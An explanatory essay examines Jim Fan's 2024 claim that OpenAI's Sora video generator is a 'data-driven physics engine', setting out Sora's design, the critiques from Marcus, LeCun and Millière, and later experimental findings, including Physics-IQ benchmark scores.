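# Jim Fan's claim that OpenAI's Sora is a data-driven physics engine

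## What Jim Fan claimed about Sora, and why

Sora was an OpenAI model that turned written descriptions into short video clips. OpenAI announced it on 15 February 2024 and closed it in 2026. Within a day of the announcement, Jim Fan, a senior AI research scientist at the chip maker NVIDIA, wrote on X that Sora was "a data-driven physics engine". He meant that a neural network had learned the rules by which things move, collide and reflect light by training on a great deal of video, without anyone programming them in. Within days, TechFinitive's *What is Sora?* contrasted his claim with a rebuttal from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

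Hardly anyone could try Sora at the time. OpenAI gave access only to red teamers, who probe a system for harmful uses, and to some visual artists, designers and film-makers (OpenAI, *Creating video from text*). Over the next nine months, it had a little over 300 early users (OpenAI, *Sora System Card*, 2024). Paying ChatGPT customers got access on 9 December (Crouse, *OpenAI's Sora*, 2024). At first, everyone else had only a brief technical report and a few dozen sample clips, many of them probably cherry-picked, according to Scientific American's *Everything to Know About OpenAI's New Text-to-Video Generator, Sora*. Fan based his argument on one of those clips.

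### How Sora made a video

OpenAI's technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), outlines the method but omits implementation details. First, a network compresses raw video in both space and time into a much smaller block of numbers. Engineers call this compressed form a latent space, and Sora worked mainly in it rather than on pixels.

The system then cuts the block into spacetime patches. In *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, described a patch as a little cuboid that spans part of the picture's width and height and a stretch of time. Patches have the same role in Sora as tokens, which are fragments of words, have in ChatGPT. The system can also treat a still image as a video one frame long.

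Next comes the training. OpenAI added random noise to the patches and trained a transformer, the type of network that also underlies ChatGPT, to recover the clean ones. Researchers call the combination a diffusion transformer. OpenAI did not publish its exact formula, but the textbook version is short. If z stands for the clean patches and ε for random noise, the network receives

z_noisy = α·z + σ·ε

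where α and σ set how much of the video survives. The network f also receives the noise level and a text caption c, and training adjusts its parameters so as to shrink the average of

‖ f(z_noisy, σ, c) − z ‖²

which is the squared distance between the network's guess and the true patches. Masses, forces and objects appear nowhere in this expression. If Sora learned any physics, it did so because physics helped to make that one number smaller.

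To produce a new clip, a GPT model first expanded the user's short prompt into a detailed caption. Sora then started from patches of noise and removed the noise over many steps, guided by the caption. Finally, a decoder that OpenAI had trained turned the finished patches into pixels.

Sora generated all the frames of a clip together, and at each step the transformer could pass information between any two patches, which is especially relevant to Fan's claim. Peebles credits this design for object permanence, meaning that things continue to exist while out of sight. If a dog walks behind a pillar, the patches where it reappears can draw directly on the patches where it went in, so the dog has a good chance of keeping its colour and its collar. A model that generates frames one at a time with a short memory may well have lost both by then.

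### Physics engines and world models

By contrast, a conventional physics engine, as Gary Marcus describes it in *No, Sora has not "learned physics"*, takes a list of objects with their locations, computes how they change over time, and lets the user render views of them. Suppose a ball is at rest 10 metres above the floor and the engine advances a tenth of a second at a time. A written rule subtracts 9.8 × 0.1 from the ball's upward velocity, and another adds velocity × 0.1 to its height. After one step the ball is falling at 0.98 metres a second and is 9.902 metres up. After two steps it is falling at 1.96 metres a second and is 9.706 metres up. When its height reaches zero, a collision rule reverses its velocity. A separate program, the renderer, draws the picture. If the virtual camera turns away, the ball stays in the list and keeps falling.

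Nobody gave Sora such a list, so Fan's phrase needs the qualifier "data-driven". A data-driven physics engine is a neural network that has learned from video, without written rules, to do what a physics engine does.

The dispute also turns on the term "world model". In the strict sense a world model predicts the next state of an environment from its present state and an action:

p(next state | state, action)

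The expression means "the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action". Besides what a single frame shows, a state includes the ball's velocity and whatever lies outside the camera's view. The action is something an agent does, such as turning a steering wheel, so a user can apply the formula to compare what would follow from turning left or right.

Sora instead learned p(video | caption). It could also continue an existing clip, which comes closer because it means predicting how a scene will go on, but the user still couldn't control the scene as it unfolded. In *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, the AI newsletter *The Batch* used an analogy to distinguish predicting an event from depicting it: one can predict that a joke will make someone smile without being able to draw the smile. Its writers nevertheless thought that a model that extrapolates scenes into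 the future must have "some understanding of the world". Many people, including Peebles when he talks about language models, use "world model" in that looser way, for any internal representation of how the world is structured.

### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI had prepared the ground for Fan. Its technical report carried "world simulators" in the title and ended with a section on abilities that, it said, had emerged in Sora as training grew. When the camera moved, people and scenery shifted consistently, as they would in three-dimensional space. People, animals and objects often persisted when something hid them or when they left the frame. Some actions left lasting traces: a painter's brush strokes stayed on the canvas, and a man's burger showed the marks of his bites. Given a caption that mentioned the video game *Minecraft*, Sora rendered the game's world and moved the player through it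 as well. (That last example is less like a playable game than it sounds, because Sora chose the player's moves itself.)

OpenAI said that it had built in no special machinery for objects or three dimensions, and that these abilities were "purely phenomena of scale". This remark was much of what made Fan's reading persuasive. If engineers had supplied a module for tracking objects, there would have been no need to ask what the network had learned.

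The same report listed failures. Sora did not accurately model many basic interactions, such as glass shattering, and eating did not always change the food correctly. Long clips lost coherence, and objects appeared from nowhere. OpenAI showed some of these failures on its announcement page. Extra wolf pups appear in a litter at play, archaeologists dig up a plastic chair that does not stay rigid, and a basketball clip contains what OpenAI called unnatural "morphing". OpenAI also warned that a cookie might show no mark after someone bites it, although the bitten burger did show one. The same kind of event came out right in one clip and wrong in another, and OpenAI published no figures on how often each happened.

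OpenAI called the scaling up of video models "a promising path" towards simulators of the physical world and presented Sora as an early point on that path. Fan claimed that Sora was already a data-driven physics engine.

### Fan's two posts

The newsletter Artificial Insights reproduced both of Fan's posts. In the first, Fan tells readers to think again if they take Sora for "a creative toy like DALLE", OpenAI's image generator. He then calls Sora a data-driven physics engine and "a simulation of many worlds, real or fantastical". He lists what he thinks the simulator has learned: intricate rendering, "intuitive" physics (the quotation marks are his), long-horizon reasoning and semantic grounding, which ties words to the things they name. Intuitive physics covers what people expect without calculating, such as that a dropped cup will fall, so even the first post did not credit Sora with Newton's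 equations. Fan adds that all of it came from "some denoising and gradient maths".

Fan then wrote that he would not be surprised if OpenAI had trained Sora on lots of synthetic video from Unreal Engine 5, a program that game studios use to build and render three-dimensional worlds. He added, "It has to be!"

Others also suspected that Sora was trained on game-engine footage. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is much more than a text-to-video generator* pointed to a car clip in which dust rises only behind the vehicle, as in a game, and to people who walk too uniformly to be real. Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Scientific American that OpenAI had likely used such footage, judging by the smoothness of the output and some of the camera angles. OpenAI never confirmed it. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, said only that the data were public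 and licensed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati doesn't know what data Sora was trained on*. The system card of December 2024 lists public data, material from partners such as the stock library Shutterstock, and datasets that OpenAI developed in-house. It does not mention Unreal Engine, though the in-house datasets could include footage made with it.

Later evidence makes the guess more plausible but doesn't settle it. Windows Central's *Was Sora AI trained using YouTube and gaming content* described Sora clips that closely resemble *Super Mario Bros*, *Call of Duty* and other games. That suggests Sora was trained on recordings of people playing, not necessarily on scenes OpenAI rendered for the purpose. Zhao (2025), in *Synthetic Video Enhances Physical Fidelity in Video Synthesis*, found that training on added computer-graphics footage can make a video model's output more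 faithful to real physics, so OpenAI would at least have had a good reason to do what Fan suspected.

Fan's main claim could still hold if Sora trained on Unreal Engine footage, as he guessed. Sora would then have partly imitated the output of a hand-written engine, so "learned from watching the world" would be too generous a description. But a network that had learned how an engine works from its output would still be a data-driven physics engine in Fan's sense.

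Fan's first post ends by predicting that adding more modalities and conditioning (more kinds of input and more ways to control the output) would produce "a full data-driven UE" that replaces every hand-engineered graphics pipeline. A graphics pipeline is the chain of programs that turns stored shapes, materials and lights into a picture. NVIDIA makes the chips that run these pipelines, and the newsletter quotes its chief executive, Jensen Huang, making a similar prediction that every pixel would soon be "generated", not rendered. Journalists picked up the idea quickly, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Sora Is Coming for Your Video Games* used Fan's phrase to explain why Sora threatened the games industry.

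In a second post, Fan corrected readers who thought he meant that Sora ran a game engine. He wrote that Sora is an end-to-end diffusion transformer that turns text or an image into video. It "learns a physics engine implicitly in the neural parameters" by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error. It does not call Unreal Engine 5 while it runs, he explained, though Unreal footage may have been in its training set. He also described Sora as a "learnable simulator, or 'world model'", but did not say which sense of "world model" he meant.

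Fan's second post simplifies one detail by describing Sora as outputting pixels directly. According to OpenAI's report, the transformer outputs compressed patches, which the decoder then converts to pixels. If there is an implicit engine, the main places to look for it are therefore the transformer and the latent space, while the decoder may account for some of the visual polish.

With this clarification, Fan claims less about how Sora works, but his claim also becomes harder to check. A programmer can read the height of a ball directly from a physics engine. Anyone looking for an engine that exists only implicitly, spread over billions of parameters, must infer it from the model's output or internal activity.

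### Two pirate ships in a cup of coffee

Fan's evidence in the first post was a single clip from OpenAI's announcement page. The prompt asked for a photorealistic close-up of two pirate ships battling in a cup of coffee. Fan went through the clip feature by feature, naming the job a conventional graphics pipeline would have to do for each.

Fan began with the two ships, which have different decorations. He wrote that the simulator "instantiates two exquisite 3D assets". In game development, an asset is a stored model that an artist has built, and instantiating it means placing a copy in the scene. Sora had only text to work from, so Fan inferred that it must implicitly turn text into three-dimensional shapes in its latent space. The ships also keep their shapes as they sail and avoid each other's paths, which he took as consistent animation of those shapes. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*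 similarly notes that the flags on both ships flutter in the same direction, as they would in a common wind.

Fan inferred fluid dynamics from the coffee, which swirls and forms foam around the hulls. He pointed out that fluid simulation is a whole subfield of computer graphics with very complex algorithms. Sora's output looks like the result of those algorithms even though the model contains none of them.

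Fan inferred from the realism of the image that Sora models how light behaves. He compared the image to the results of ray tracing, in which a program follows individual light rays as they bounce between surfaces, so that reflections and shadows fall where they should. The clip also looks like tilt-shift photography, in which only a narrow band of the picture is sharp and everything seems miniature. He took this as a sign that the simulator accounted for how small a cup is compared with an ocean.

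His last point is the strongest. No such scene exists, so Sora cannot have replayed footage of it, yet Fan wrote that the engine "still implements the correct physical rules that we expect".

The inference about scale is weak. The prompt itself asks for a close-up, and a GPT model expanded it before Sora received it, so that model could have added a request for a miniature look. The inference about the ships is better, because it needs some explanation that two objects keep their identity through a moving shot. But a flaw in the clip is evidence against stored assets. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* reports that after the camera's movement carries the rim of the cup out of the frame, the rim comes up out of the waves. In a conventional engine, the cup would have stayed where the program put it.

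It is not obvious which rules are correct for the fluid. In a real cup, surface tension dominates any ripple shorter than about 1.7 centimetres, and coffee does not heave and froth like a stormy sea. But viewers expect an ocean around a pirate ship, and the coffee in the clip moves like one. Fan's phrase "that we expect" therefore fits the clip better than "correct" does.

### The argument behind the phrase

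The clip illustrates the claim, but the reason why a network like Sora should contain a physics engine at all is more general. Fan never set it out in full. Put into steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. The pixels of a video depend on the shapes in the scene, on the light that falls on them and on how things move.
2. Training rewards a network for predicting video accurately, and for nothing else.
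3. The network is finite. It cannot memorise every video it trains on, still less every video that someone might ask for.
4. To predict accurately across so many scenes, it must therefore learn the causes behind the pixels: shape, light and motion.
5. Sora does predict accurately across many scenes, including scenes that nobody has ever filmed.
6. So Sora has learned a model of those causes, which is to say a data-driven physics engine.

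Some arithmetic helps explain the third step. A network with ten billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes. (The ten billion is only for illustration, since OpenAI did not publish Sora's size.) That is enough space for about two minutes of uncompressed high-definition video at 24 frames a second, or about nine hours at 5 megabits a second, which is roughly the rate streaming services use. Companies train video models on vastly more footage than that. So the network has to discard most of the detail, and it does best by keeping what is useful in many videos. How things fall is useful in far more videos than the pattern on one particular curtain.

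Nando de Freitas, then a research director at Google DeepMind, defended Fan with the same reasoning. He argued that a finite neural network can predict what will happen in any situation only by learning an internal model that allows such predictions, and that this model would include intuitive laws of physics. He also expected machines to reason about physics better than people do, given more and better data, more computing power and further training on feedback.

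De Freitas's principle applies only to a network that can predict what will happen in *any* situation, and by OpenAI's own account, Sora could not predict what happens when a glass breaks. Getting from his principle to Fan's conclusion requires the fifth step, which can hold to varying degrees. A network that predicts well in some situations may have learned the causes at work in those but be unreliable elsewhere. Fan's word "intuitive" is compatible with a partial physics engine of this kind, though his remark about correct physical rules is less so.

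After the release of Sora's successor, Sora 2, Peebles gave Sequoia Capital OpenAI's own version of the argument. He argued that language models can only get good at predicting the next token by developing an internal representation of how the world works: "You need to simulate things." He thought the same was true of video, and he added a point that de Freitas's version lacks. One network has to handle street scenes, cartoons and filmed conversations, and he said this variety pushes it to find concepts that apply to all of them. He conceded that while the way people walk through scenes in anime may be instructive, a flying dragon probably teaches a network little about aerodynamics.

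All three men's arguments depend on the word "must" in the fourth step. A network with finite memory has to compress, but that doesn't by itself mean the best compression it can find consists of shapes, light and motion. It could also save space by learning regularities in how scenes usually look. Marcus thought Sora had learned regularities of that kind and no physics.

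## The objections, and the replies to them

Marcus made his case in two essays. *Sora’s Surreal Physics* came out the day after the announcement and disputed OpenAI's suggestion that video models lead towards general simulators of the physical world. *No, Sora has not "learned physics"* answered David Friedberg, a host of the *All-In* podcast, who had said that Sora learned physics "on its own". Neither essay was a reply to Fan, but Friedberg's claim is close to Fan's, so most of the objections apply to both.

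### How the world looks and how it works

In the second essay, Marcus calls Sora "at best a semi-reliable guide to how the world looks", which he thinks is fundamentally different from a guide to how it works. The laws of physics concern objects, and a physics engine keeps track of objects, but Sora has only images. So he argues that when the physically correct continuation of a scene is not the smoothest sequence of images, Sora produces the smoother sequence.

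His examples come from OpenAI's own clips. In the clip with the archaeologists, a plastic chair changes shape and floats. A man in a tan shirt walks behind a man in a blue shirt, and after the camera pans round, he has vanished. Wolf pups appear and disappear. On a building site, a vehicle drives over pipes that seem to lie almost flat, and a few seconds later the same pipes are stacked several feet high.

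The vanishing man matters most to Marcus because the disappearance is a failure of object permanence. He cites the developmental psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Renée Baillargeon, whose work suggests that infants have some grasp of object permanence by four or five months. He doubts that a system without stable representations of lasting things deserves to be called a world model. The design that Peebles credits for object permanence doesn't remove the difficulty, because it lets the transformer use earlier frames that show the man but doesn't force it to.

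Marcus also predicted that many of these faults would be hard to fix. Real footage doesn't show men vanishing, so Sora cannot have copied this from its training videos. He compared such faults to chatbots' hallucinations. In both cases, he argued, the network loses detail when it compresses its data, and decompressing the result produces things that weren't there. "More data won't solve that problem," he wrote. He added that nobody can give such a system a rule that guarantees it won't invent or delete objects.

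Marcus is right that training cannot guarantee correct physics, because it lowers the average error, and a low average still allows an occasional absurdity. His claim about data is weaker, because if the faults come from lossy compression, a larger network that loses less should make fewer of them. In December 2024, when OpenAI opened Sora to paying customers, Marcus wrote that the problems persisted, based on Mashable's report of tests by the video reviewer Marques Brownlee. He took this as another failure of the idea, which he traces to John Locke, that one can learn physics from sense data alone. But OpenAI had not disclosed how much data or computing power went into either version, so comparing them could not show the effect of scale.

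### A note on Fan's post

One objection addressed Fan directly. X lets volunteers propose corrections to posts, known as Community Notes, and rate each other's proposals. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024) preserves a note proposed for Fan's first post. The note says Sora is not a data-driven physics engine because it "doesn't use real 3D objects". It adds that users have no control over the result and that Sora will not replace hand-engineered graphics pipelines, and it quotes OpenAI's statement that it trained diffusion models on videos and images.

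Raters disagreed about the note. According to Birdwatch Archive, one volunteer rated it "helpful" on the morning of 16 February. An hour and a half later, another rated it "not helpful" and ticked the box for missing key points. The archive dates a "somewhat helpful" rating to 18 February.

Fan invited the remark about 3D objects by writing that the simulator "instantiates" 3D assets, but it doesn't apply to his clarified claim that the engine is implicit in the network's parameters. The quotation from OpenAI doesn't refute that claim either, since it describes the training, and the dispute is about what the training produced. The remark about control is a stronger objection, because game developers want a physics engine so that when a player kicks a ball, the engine works out where it goes.

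### One plausible video

In a post quoted in VIVE's *Sora's Spark in the World Models Debate* (2024), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argues that realistic videos do not indicate an understanding of the physical world. He reasons that many videos would suit any given prompt, and a generator "merely needs to produce *one* sample to succeed".

Suppose the prompt is "a car brakes at a wet junction". A viewer would find the clip plausible whether the car stops at the line or skids past it. A driver, or a program that drives, needs to know which will happen if this car brakes now, at this speed, and whether braking a second earlier would change the outcome. A world model in the strict sense must predict both. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the same standard to models meant for driving and robotics, judging them by whether the output changes when the input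 changes.

A single clip is even weaker evidence if it was chosen from several. If a model got the physics right in one clip out of ten, someone who made twenty clips would have a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent, of getting at least one correct clip to publish. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how many attempts it had made at the pirate ship clip.

*The Batch* draws a similar distinction between predicting an event and depicting it. The pirate clip illustrates this well, because the sea and the cup's rim that surfaces in it both look right, and only the transition between them is impossible. But *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* takes a milder view than LeCun's. It calls Sora's world model "clearly flawed" because it produces inconsistent three-dimensional structures, but still regards it as a promising step.

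LeCun also argued that modeling the world for action by generating pixels is "wasteful and doomed to failure", in a post that Landymore quotes in *OpenAI’s Video-Generating AI Is “Doomed to Failure,” Says Meta’s Top AI Scientist*. He compared it to analysis by synthesis, a largely abandoned approach in which a program interprets a picture by trying to generate a matching one. A robot crossing a garden needs to know where the trees are, not how each leaf moves, but a model that generates the whole picture must place every leaf.

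LeCun conceded that text poses less of a problem because it consists of a finite number of symbols. A language model can give a probability to each of the perhaps 100,000 possible next tokens. But one high-definition frame has about two million pixels at 24 bits each, which allows for about 2 to the power of 50 million different frames. He concluded that generative models will fail for sensory input, according to The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end*.

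LeCun had an alternative to promote. In the same week, Meta released V-JEPA (JEPA stands for "joint embedding predictive architecture"), which learns by predicting an abstract description of the hidden parts of a video and can leave out whatever it cannot predict. Meta claimed that being able to leave things out made training 1.5 to 6 times as efficient.

Sora's latent space partly answers the objection that generating pixels is wasteful, because compression has already discarded some detail. However, the patches must still hold enough information for the decoder to draw details such as leaves. A wasteful method can also still work, and LeCun himself wrote that there is "nothing wrong" with generating pixels if the purpose is to make videos.

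His arguments therefore apply to only some of Fan's claims. They show that one good clip is not enough to infer that Sora learned correct physical rules, and they count heavily against calling it a world model in the strict sense. They do not show that it learned no physics. Sora's lack of an input for actions limits what users can feed into it, but a network without one could still have learned a good deal about how cars skid.

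### Fan's answer to the critics

One objection is that Sora merely manipulates pixels. By 19 February, Fan and other defenders had rejected this as reductionist, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI Sora launch leads to industry debate* (2024). In the central sentence of his reply, which the philosopher Raphaël Millière quotes in *Are Video Generation Models World Simulators?* (2024), Fan argues that Sora must learn "implicit forms of text-to-3D", along with three-dimensional transformations, ray-traced rendering and physical rules, in order to model the pixels as accurately as possible.

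Fan has a point about the word "merely". A conventional physics engine also only changes numbers in a computer's memory, and some of those numbers count as a ball's height only because of how the program uses them. If Sora uses some of its internal numbers in a similar way, it makes little difference that the final output is an image. But showing that it does requires evidence from inside the network, and Fan's assertion that it "must" is not such evidence.

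Fan did not deny the errors. BTW Media's *Sora won't replace humans and here's why* attributes two possible explanations to him: the model has no understanding of physics and just assembles pixels, or it is attempting an internal physics engine that works poorly. Marcus's examples are consistent with either explanation.

Other defenders pointed out that people are poor physicists too. Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, said that people mostly rely on folk physics, or rules of thumb about how things behave. Psychologists have long found that these rules can be wrong. Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green reported in *Curvilinear Motion in the Absence of External Forces* (1980) that many students expected a ball leaving a curved tube to keep curving, though it goes straight. Such mistakes don't mean that the students had no model of moving objects.

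This reply works for the coffee, and perhaps for broken glass, where most people's expectations are vague, but not for the man in the tan shirt. Object permanence is the part of folk physics that infants already have, and a student who is wrong about the curved tube still expects the ball to exist when it comes out.

### Strong and weak simulation

In his essay, Millière takes a position between Fan and Marcus by distinguishing two senses of "simulation". In the strong sense, a system simulates a scene if it represents the scene's present state, runs that state forward in time and bases its predictions on the result. Physics engines do this, and some cognitive scientists think that people do something similar, if more roughly, when they judge whether a tower of blocks will topple. In the weak sense, the system only needs internal representations of physical properties, such as how far away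 things are, that shape its output.

Millière denies that Sora simulates in the strong sense. Sora never computes the state of a scene at one moment and then derives the next moment from it. It works on all the frames together, so its successive steps do not correspond to moments in the scene.

He leaves the weak sense open, and his reason for taking it seriously comes from research on image generators. In *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023), Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg studied Stable Diffusion, which makes still pictures in much the way that Sora makes video. Its developers had trained it on pictures and captions, with no measurements of depth. The three researchers recorded its activations, the numbers that its layers compute on the way to a picture, and trained probes to read properties of the scene from them. A probe is a very simple model. For depth, it has roughly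 the form

d = w·a + b

where a is the list of activations for one region of the picture, d is the estimated depth there, and w and b are weights that the researchers fit using depth maps from a separate program. A probe like this can only add up activations in fixed proportions, so it is too simple to work out depth for itself. If it succeeds, the information was already there in an accessible form. The probes could read off both depth and the division between the main object and its background, and they could do so early in the process, when a person would still see mostly noise.

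Information can be present in a network without having any effect, so the researchers also tested whether changing it would change the picture. They altered the activations until the probe's output showed the main object somewhere else, kept the caption and the starting noise the same, and let the network finish the picture. The object moved accordingly. Stable Diffusion therefore uses these representations to compose a scene, which is what weak simulation requires.

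How far this carries over to Sora is uncertain. Depth and foreground are geometric features of a still scene, but physics in Fan's sense also involves velocity, solidity and weight, which a still-image generator has little need to represent. OpenAI never released Sora's parameters, so outside researchers could not repeat the experiment on it.

The errors Marcus cites are much better evidence against strong simulation than against weak. A network can have an inaccurate representation, or have a good one and fail to use it in some scenes. Even hand-written engines make errors. After two steps, or a fifth of a second, the engine in the earlier example put the ball at 9.706 metres, while the exact formula, 10 − ½ × 9.8 × 0.2², gives 9.804. It was nearly ten centimetres out, but it was still a physics engine. Such an engine does not lose the ball, however. A man vanishing from a scene is good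 evidence that Sora keeps no list of the people in it, but this could also happen with a network that represents the depth of everything it does draw. Errors do limit how much credit a weak simulator deserves, and if they were common enough, there would be little correct behaviour left for hidden physics to explain.

### The gap in the argument from training

Fan and de Freitas's argument overlooks shortcuts, which also reduce the training error as long as they fit the training videos.

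Falling objects show how small the difference can be. An object dropped from a height of h metres takes √(2h/9.8) seconds to land. Imagine that every fall in the training videos starts between one and three metres up, and that a network learns a straight line instead of the law:

time = 0.286 + 0.165 × h

For a drop of two metres, the law gives 0.639 seconds and the line gives 0.616. The gap is about half a frame at 24 frames a second, and it is rarely wider for drops between one and three metres, so training would barely distinguish the two. For a drop of 20 metres, the law gives 2.02 seconds and the line gives almost 3.6, so the object would stay in the air for about 38 frames too long. The line also gives a fall time of 0.29 seconds for an object that is already on the floor.

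The training formula also weights errors by how much of the video they occupy, regardless of how badly they violate physics. If a man in the background covers one per cent of the picture and disappears, the error falls on about one per cent of the patches. A slightly wrong texture on the ground could add more to the total error. This is a plausible reason for the pattern Marcus describes, in which smooth images take priority over persistent objects.

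Peebles's point about variety is the best reply for Fan's side. If the training videos also include falls from balconies and cliffs, the straight line no longer fits them all well. A network could add a second line for balconies and a third for cliffs, but each takes up capacity, and at some point the square root would take up less. So variety does push the network towards learning causes. How hard it pushes depends on what the videos contain and on whether gradient descent finds the more compact solution. The argument establishes that Sora learned some regularities that hold across many videos, but not that they are the laws of motion. *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, a later experimental paper, states the test that would tell them apart: a model that has learned the true law should also make correct predictions in situations it has never seen.

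### Where the sides part

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?*, describe the debate as one between world models that discover laws of physics and sophisticated pixel predictors. Weak simulation falls between the two, and a model could do well by one side's standard while failing by another's. The disagreement comes down to four questions:

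1. **Does the model represent physical properties?** Fan says that it must. Marcus says that Sora models no actual physics at all. Probes and interventions can decide the matter for a model whose parameters researchers can inspect.
2. **Does it generalise beyond its data?** Fan relied on the fact that nobody has filmed pirate ships in a coffee cup. But the training set may well have included ships, storms and coffee, and, as VIVE notes, outsiders could not tell how far Sora's clips departed from it.
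3. **Does scale remove the errors?** The Sora team expected further scaling to improve the model's physics and its grasp of cause and effect, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is the GPT-1 of video*. Marcus expected the faults to remain, because he puts them down to the method.
4. **Can it predict the results of actions?** LeCun's case rests on this one. Sora accepted no actions while a scene unfolded, so answering it takes a different kind of video model, one that a user or a robot can steer.

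## What experiments show about physics in video models

Most of the relevant experiments used models other than the February 2024 version of Sora, so they are only indirect evidence about what Sora had learned. They bear more directly on the argument behind Fan's claim, because if prediction forces any finite network to learn physics, these networks should have learned it too.

### Balls on a blank background

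In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Bingyi Kang, Yang Yue and colleagues trained models with Sora's general design only on simulated two-dimensional videos. A conventional physics engine produced the videos, so the researchers knew what every frame should show. The scenes showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball flying sideways and falling. The models received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest of each 32-frame clip.

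The researchers then measured the speed of each ball in the generated frames and averaged the difference from the true speed:

error = average of | v_true − v_generated |

For constant motion, a model with 310 million parameters and three million training videos had an error of 0.012 on new videos within the range of speeds and sizes it had trained on. The measuring method itself gave an error of 0.010 on perfect videos, so the model had almost no room to improve. Outside the training range, the model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as large.

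More data did not reliably reduce errors outside the training range. A model with 90 million parameters had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 there after training on 30,000, 300,000 and three million videos. Increasing the model's size to 456 million parameters did not help either. The straight line that fits short falls has the same problem, but this setting was easier because the only law to learn was that the ball's speed stays the same.

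Kang and colleagues trained a video model on balls moving at speeds between 2.5 and 4.0, then tested it on slower balls, at 1.0 to 2.5. When all the training balls had moved from left to right, the model generated videos in which the slow balls sped up. When the researchers mirrored some of the training videos so that balls moved in both directions, a slow ball rolling to the right would sometimes reverse after the third frame and roll back to the left without hitting anything.

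The mirrored videos obey the same law as the originals, so training on them would not have made a model that had learned the law less accurate. The researchers conclude that the model finds the training example closest to the opening frames and continues as that example did. A leftward ball is a little odd as the closest match, since a ball moving right at 2.5 is nearer in velocity. Perhaps a slow ball moves so little in three frames that they look much like the start of a video in either direction.

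To find out what counts as close, the researchers tested pairs of features against each other. For instance, they trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then showed it a blue ball, which turned into a blue square. In all 1,400 tests of this kind, the model kept the colour and changed the shape. Across the feature pairs, colour mattered most, followed by size, speed and shape. Kang and colleagues suggest that this may be why commercial video models have trouble preserving shapes, and the archaeologists' plastic chair would fit that explanation.

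The results for new combinations support Fan's claim more. The videos showed a red ball and four other objects, chosen from eight kinds, falling and hitting each other. Of the 70 possible combinations, the researchers kept ten for testing. People judged that 67 per cent of the generated clips broke the laws of physics when the model had trained on six combinations, 18 per cent after 30 and 10 per cent after 60. For a smaller model trained on all 60, the figure was 24 per cent, so size helped too. The researchers attribute the improvement mainly to variety, but the number of videos also rose from 600,000 to six million, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

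Fan's best example, pirate ships in a coffee cup, is a new combination of familiar things, so it shows a kind of generalisation that these networks could manage rather than the kind at which they failed. The models also handled narrow gaps in the range of training speeds, and collisions at speeds surrounded by those in the training data. A commercial model trained on a vast amount of footage may rarely have to generate an everyday scene far from anything in that footage, so its output could look right most of the time even if the model had learned no general law.

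However, these networks were small, and each learned from a narrow set of scenes. Peebles expects variety to lead a network to learn causes, and balls on a blank background offer very little variety. The experiment refutes the claim that accurate prediction by itself requires learning the laws of motion, but it doesn't show what a much larger network would learn from most of the world's video.

### Filmed experiments

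Motamed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested existing models on real events, using a test they call Physics-IQ. They filmed 66 small experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck standing in the middle, twice each from three angles. Each video lasts eight seconds. A model receives either the first three seconds or only the last frame of that segment, usually with a caption that doesn't give away the outcome, and has to generate the remaining five seconds.

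To score a continuation, a program marks the pixels that change from frame to frame, which gives a map of where things moved. It then compares the map with that of the real film:

overlap = area where both show movement ÷ area where either does

If the real and generated dominoes each move through 100 squares of the picture, with 50 squares in common, the overlap is 50/150, or one third. Two variants of this measure also account for when the movement happens and how much there is. A fourth measure compares the pixels directly. Since no two real runs are identical, the researchers scale the result so that a video of a second real run would score 100.

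The best model, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5 when given several frames. Runway Gen 3 led the models given a single frame, with 22.8. Sora had the lowest score, 10.0.

Yet Sora's videos looked the most real. Motamed and colleagues showed the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated clips and had it pick out the generated one. It was right 55.6 per cent of the time for Sora, where guessing would give 50, and at least 74.8 per cent for every other model. Across the eight set-ups, the researchers found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy (r = −0.46). With only eight data points, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.7 to count as significant, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, though it is good evidence that a model can have one without the other. In one Runway clip, each frame looks fine by itself, but a burning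 match goes down into a glass of water, and a candle appears there and catches light.

Sora often cut to a new camera angle although the prompt asked for a fixed one, and such cuts greatly lower the score. The researchers expected a version that kept the camera still to do substantially better. When people compared clips from 25 of the experiments, they preferred VideoPoet's to Sora's by 19 to 6, though the cuts may have influenced them too. The results came out in January 2025, so the version tested was probably the one OpenAI had started selling a month earlier, not the one that made the pirate ship video.

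### Higher scores, and what they measure

Scores on Physics-IQ have since roughly doubled. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports results for the largest new model from NVIDIA, Fan's employer. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) tests Sora 2 and five other models and also checks the test itself. All scores below use the original scale.

| Model | Date | Input | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
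| Sora | January 2025 | one frame | 10.0 | Motamed and colleagues |
| Runway Gen 3 | January 2025 | one frame | 22.8 | Motamed and colleagues |
| VideoPoet | January 2025 | several frames | 29.5 | Motamed and colleagues |
| Sora 2 | October 2025 | one frame | 42.8 | Rädsch and colleagues |
| Sora 2 | April 2026 | one frame | 12.7 | Rädsch and colleagues |
| Cosmos 3 Super | June 2026 | one frame | 43.8 | *Cosmos 3* |
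| Cosmos 3 Super | June 2026 | video | 59.7 | *Cosmos 3* |

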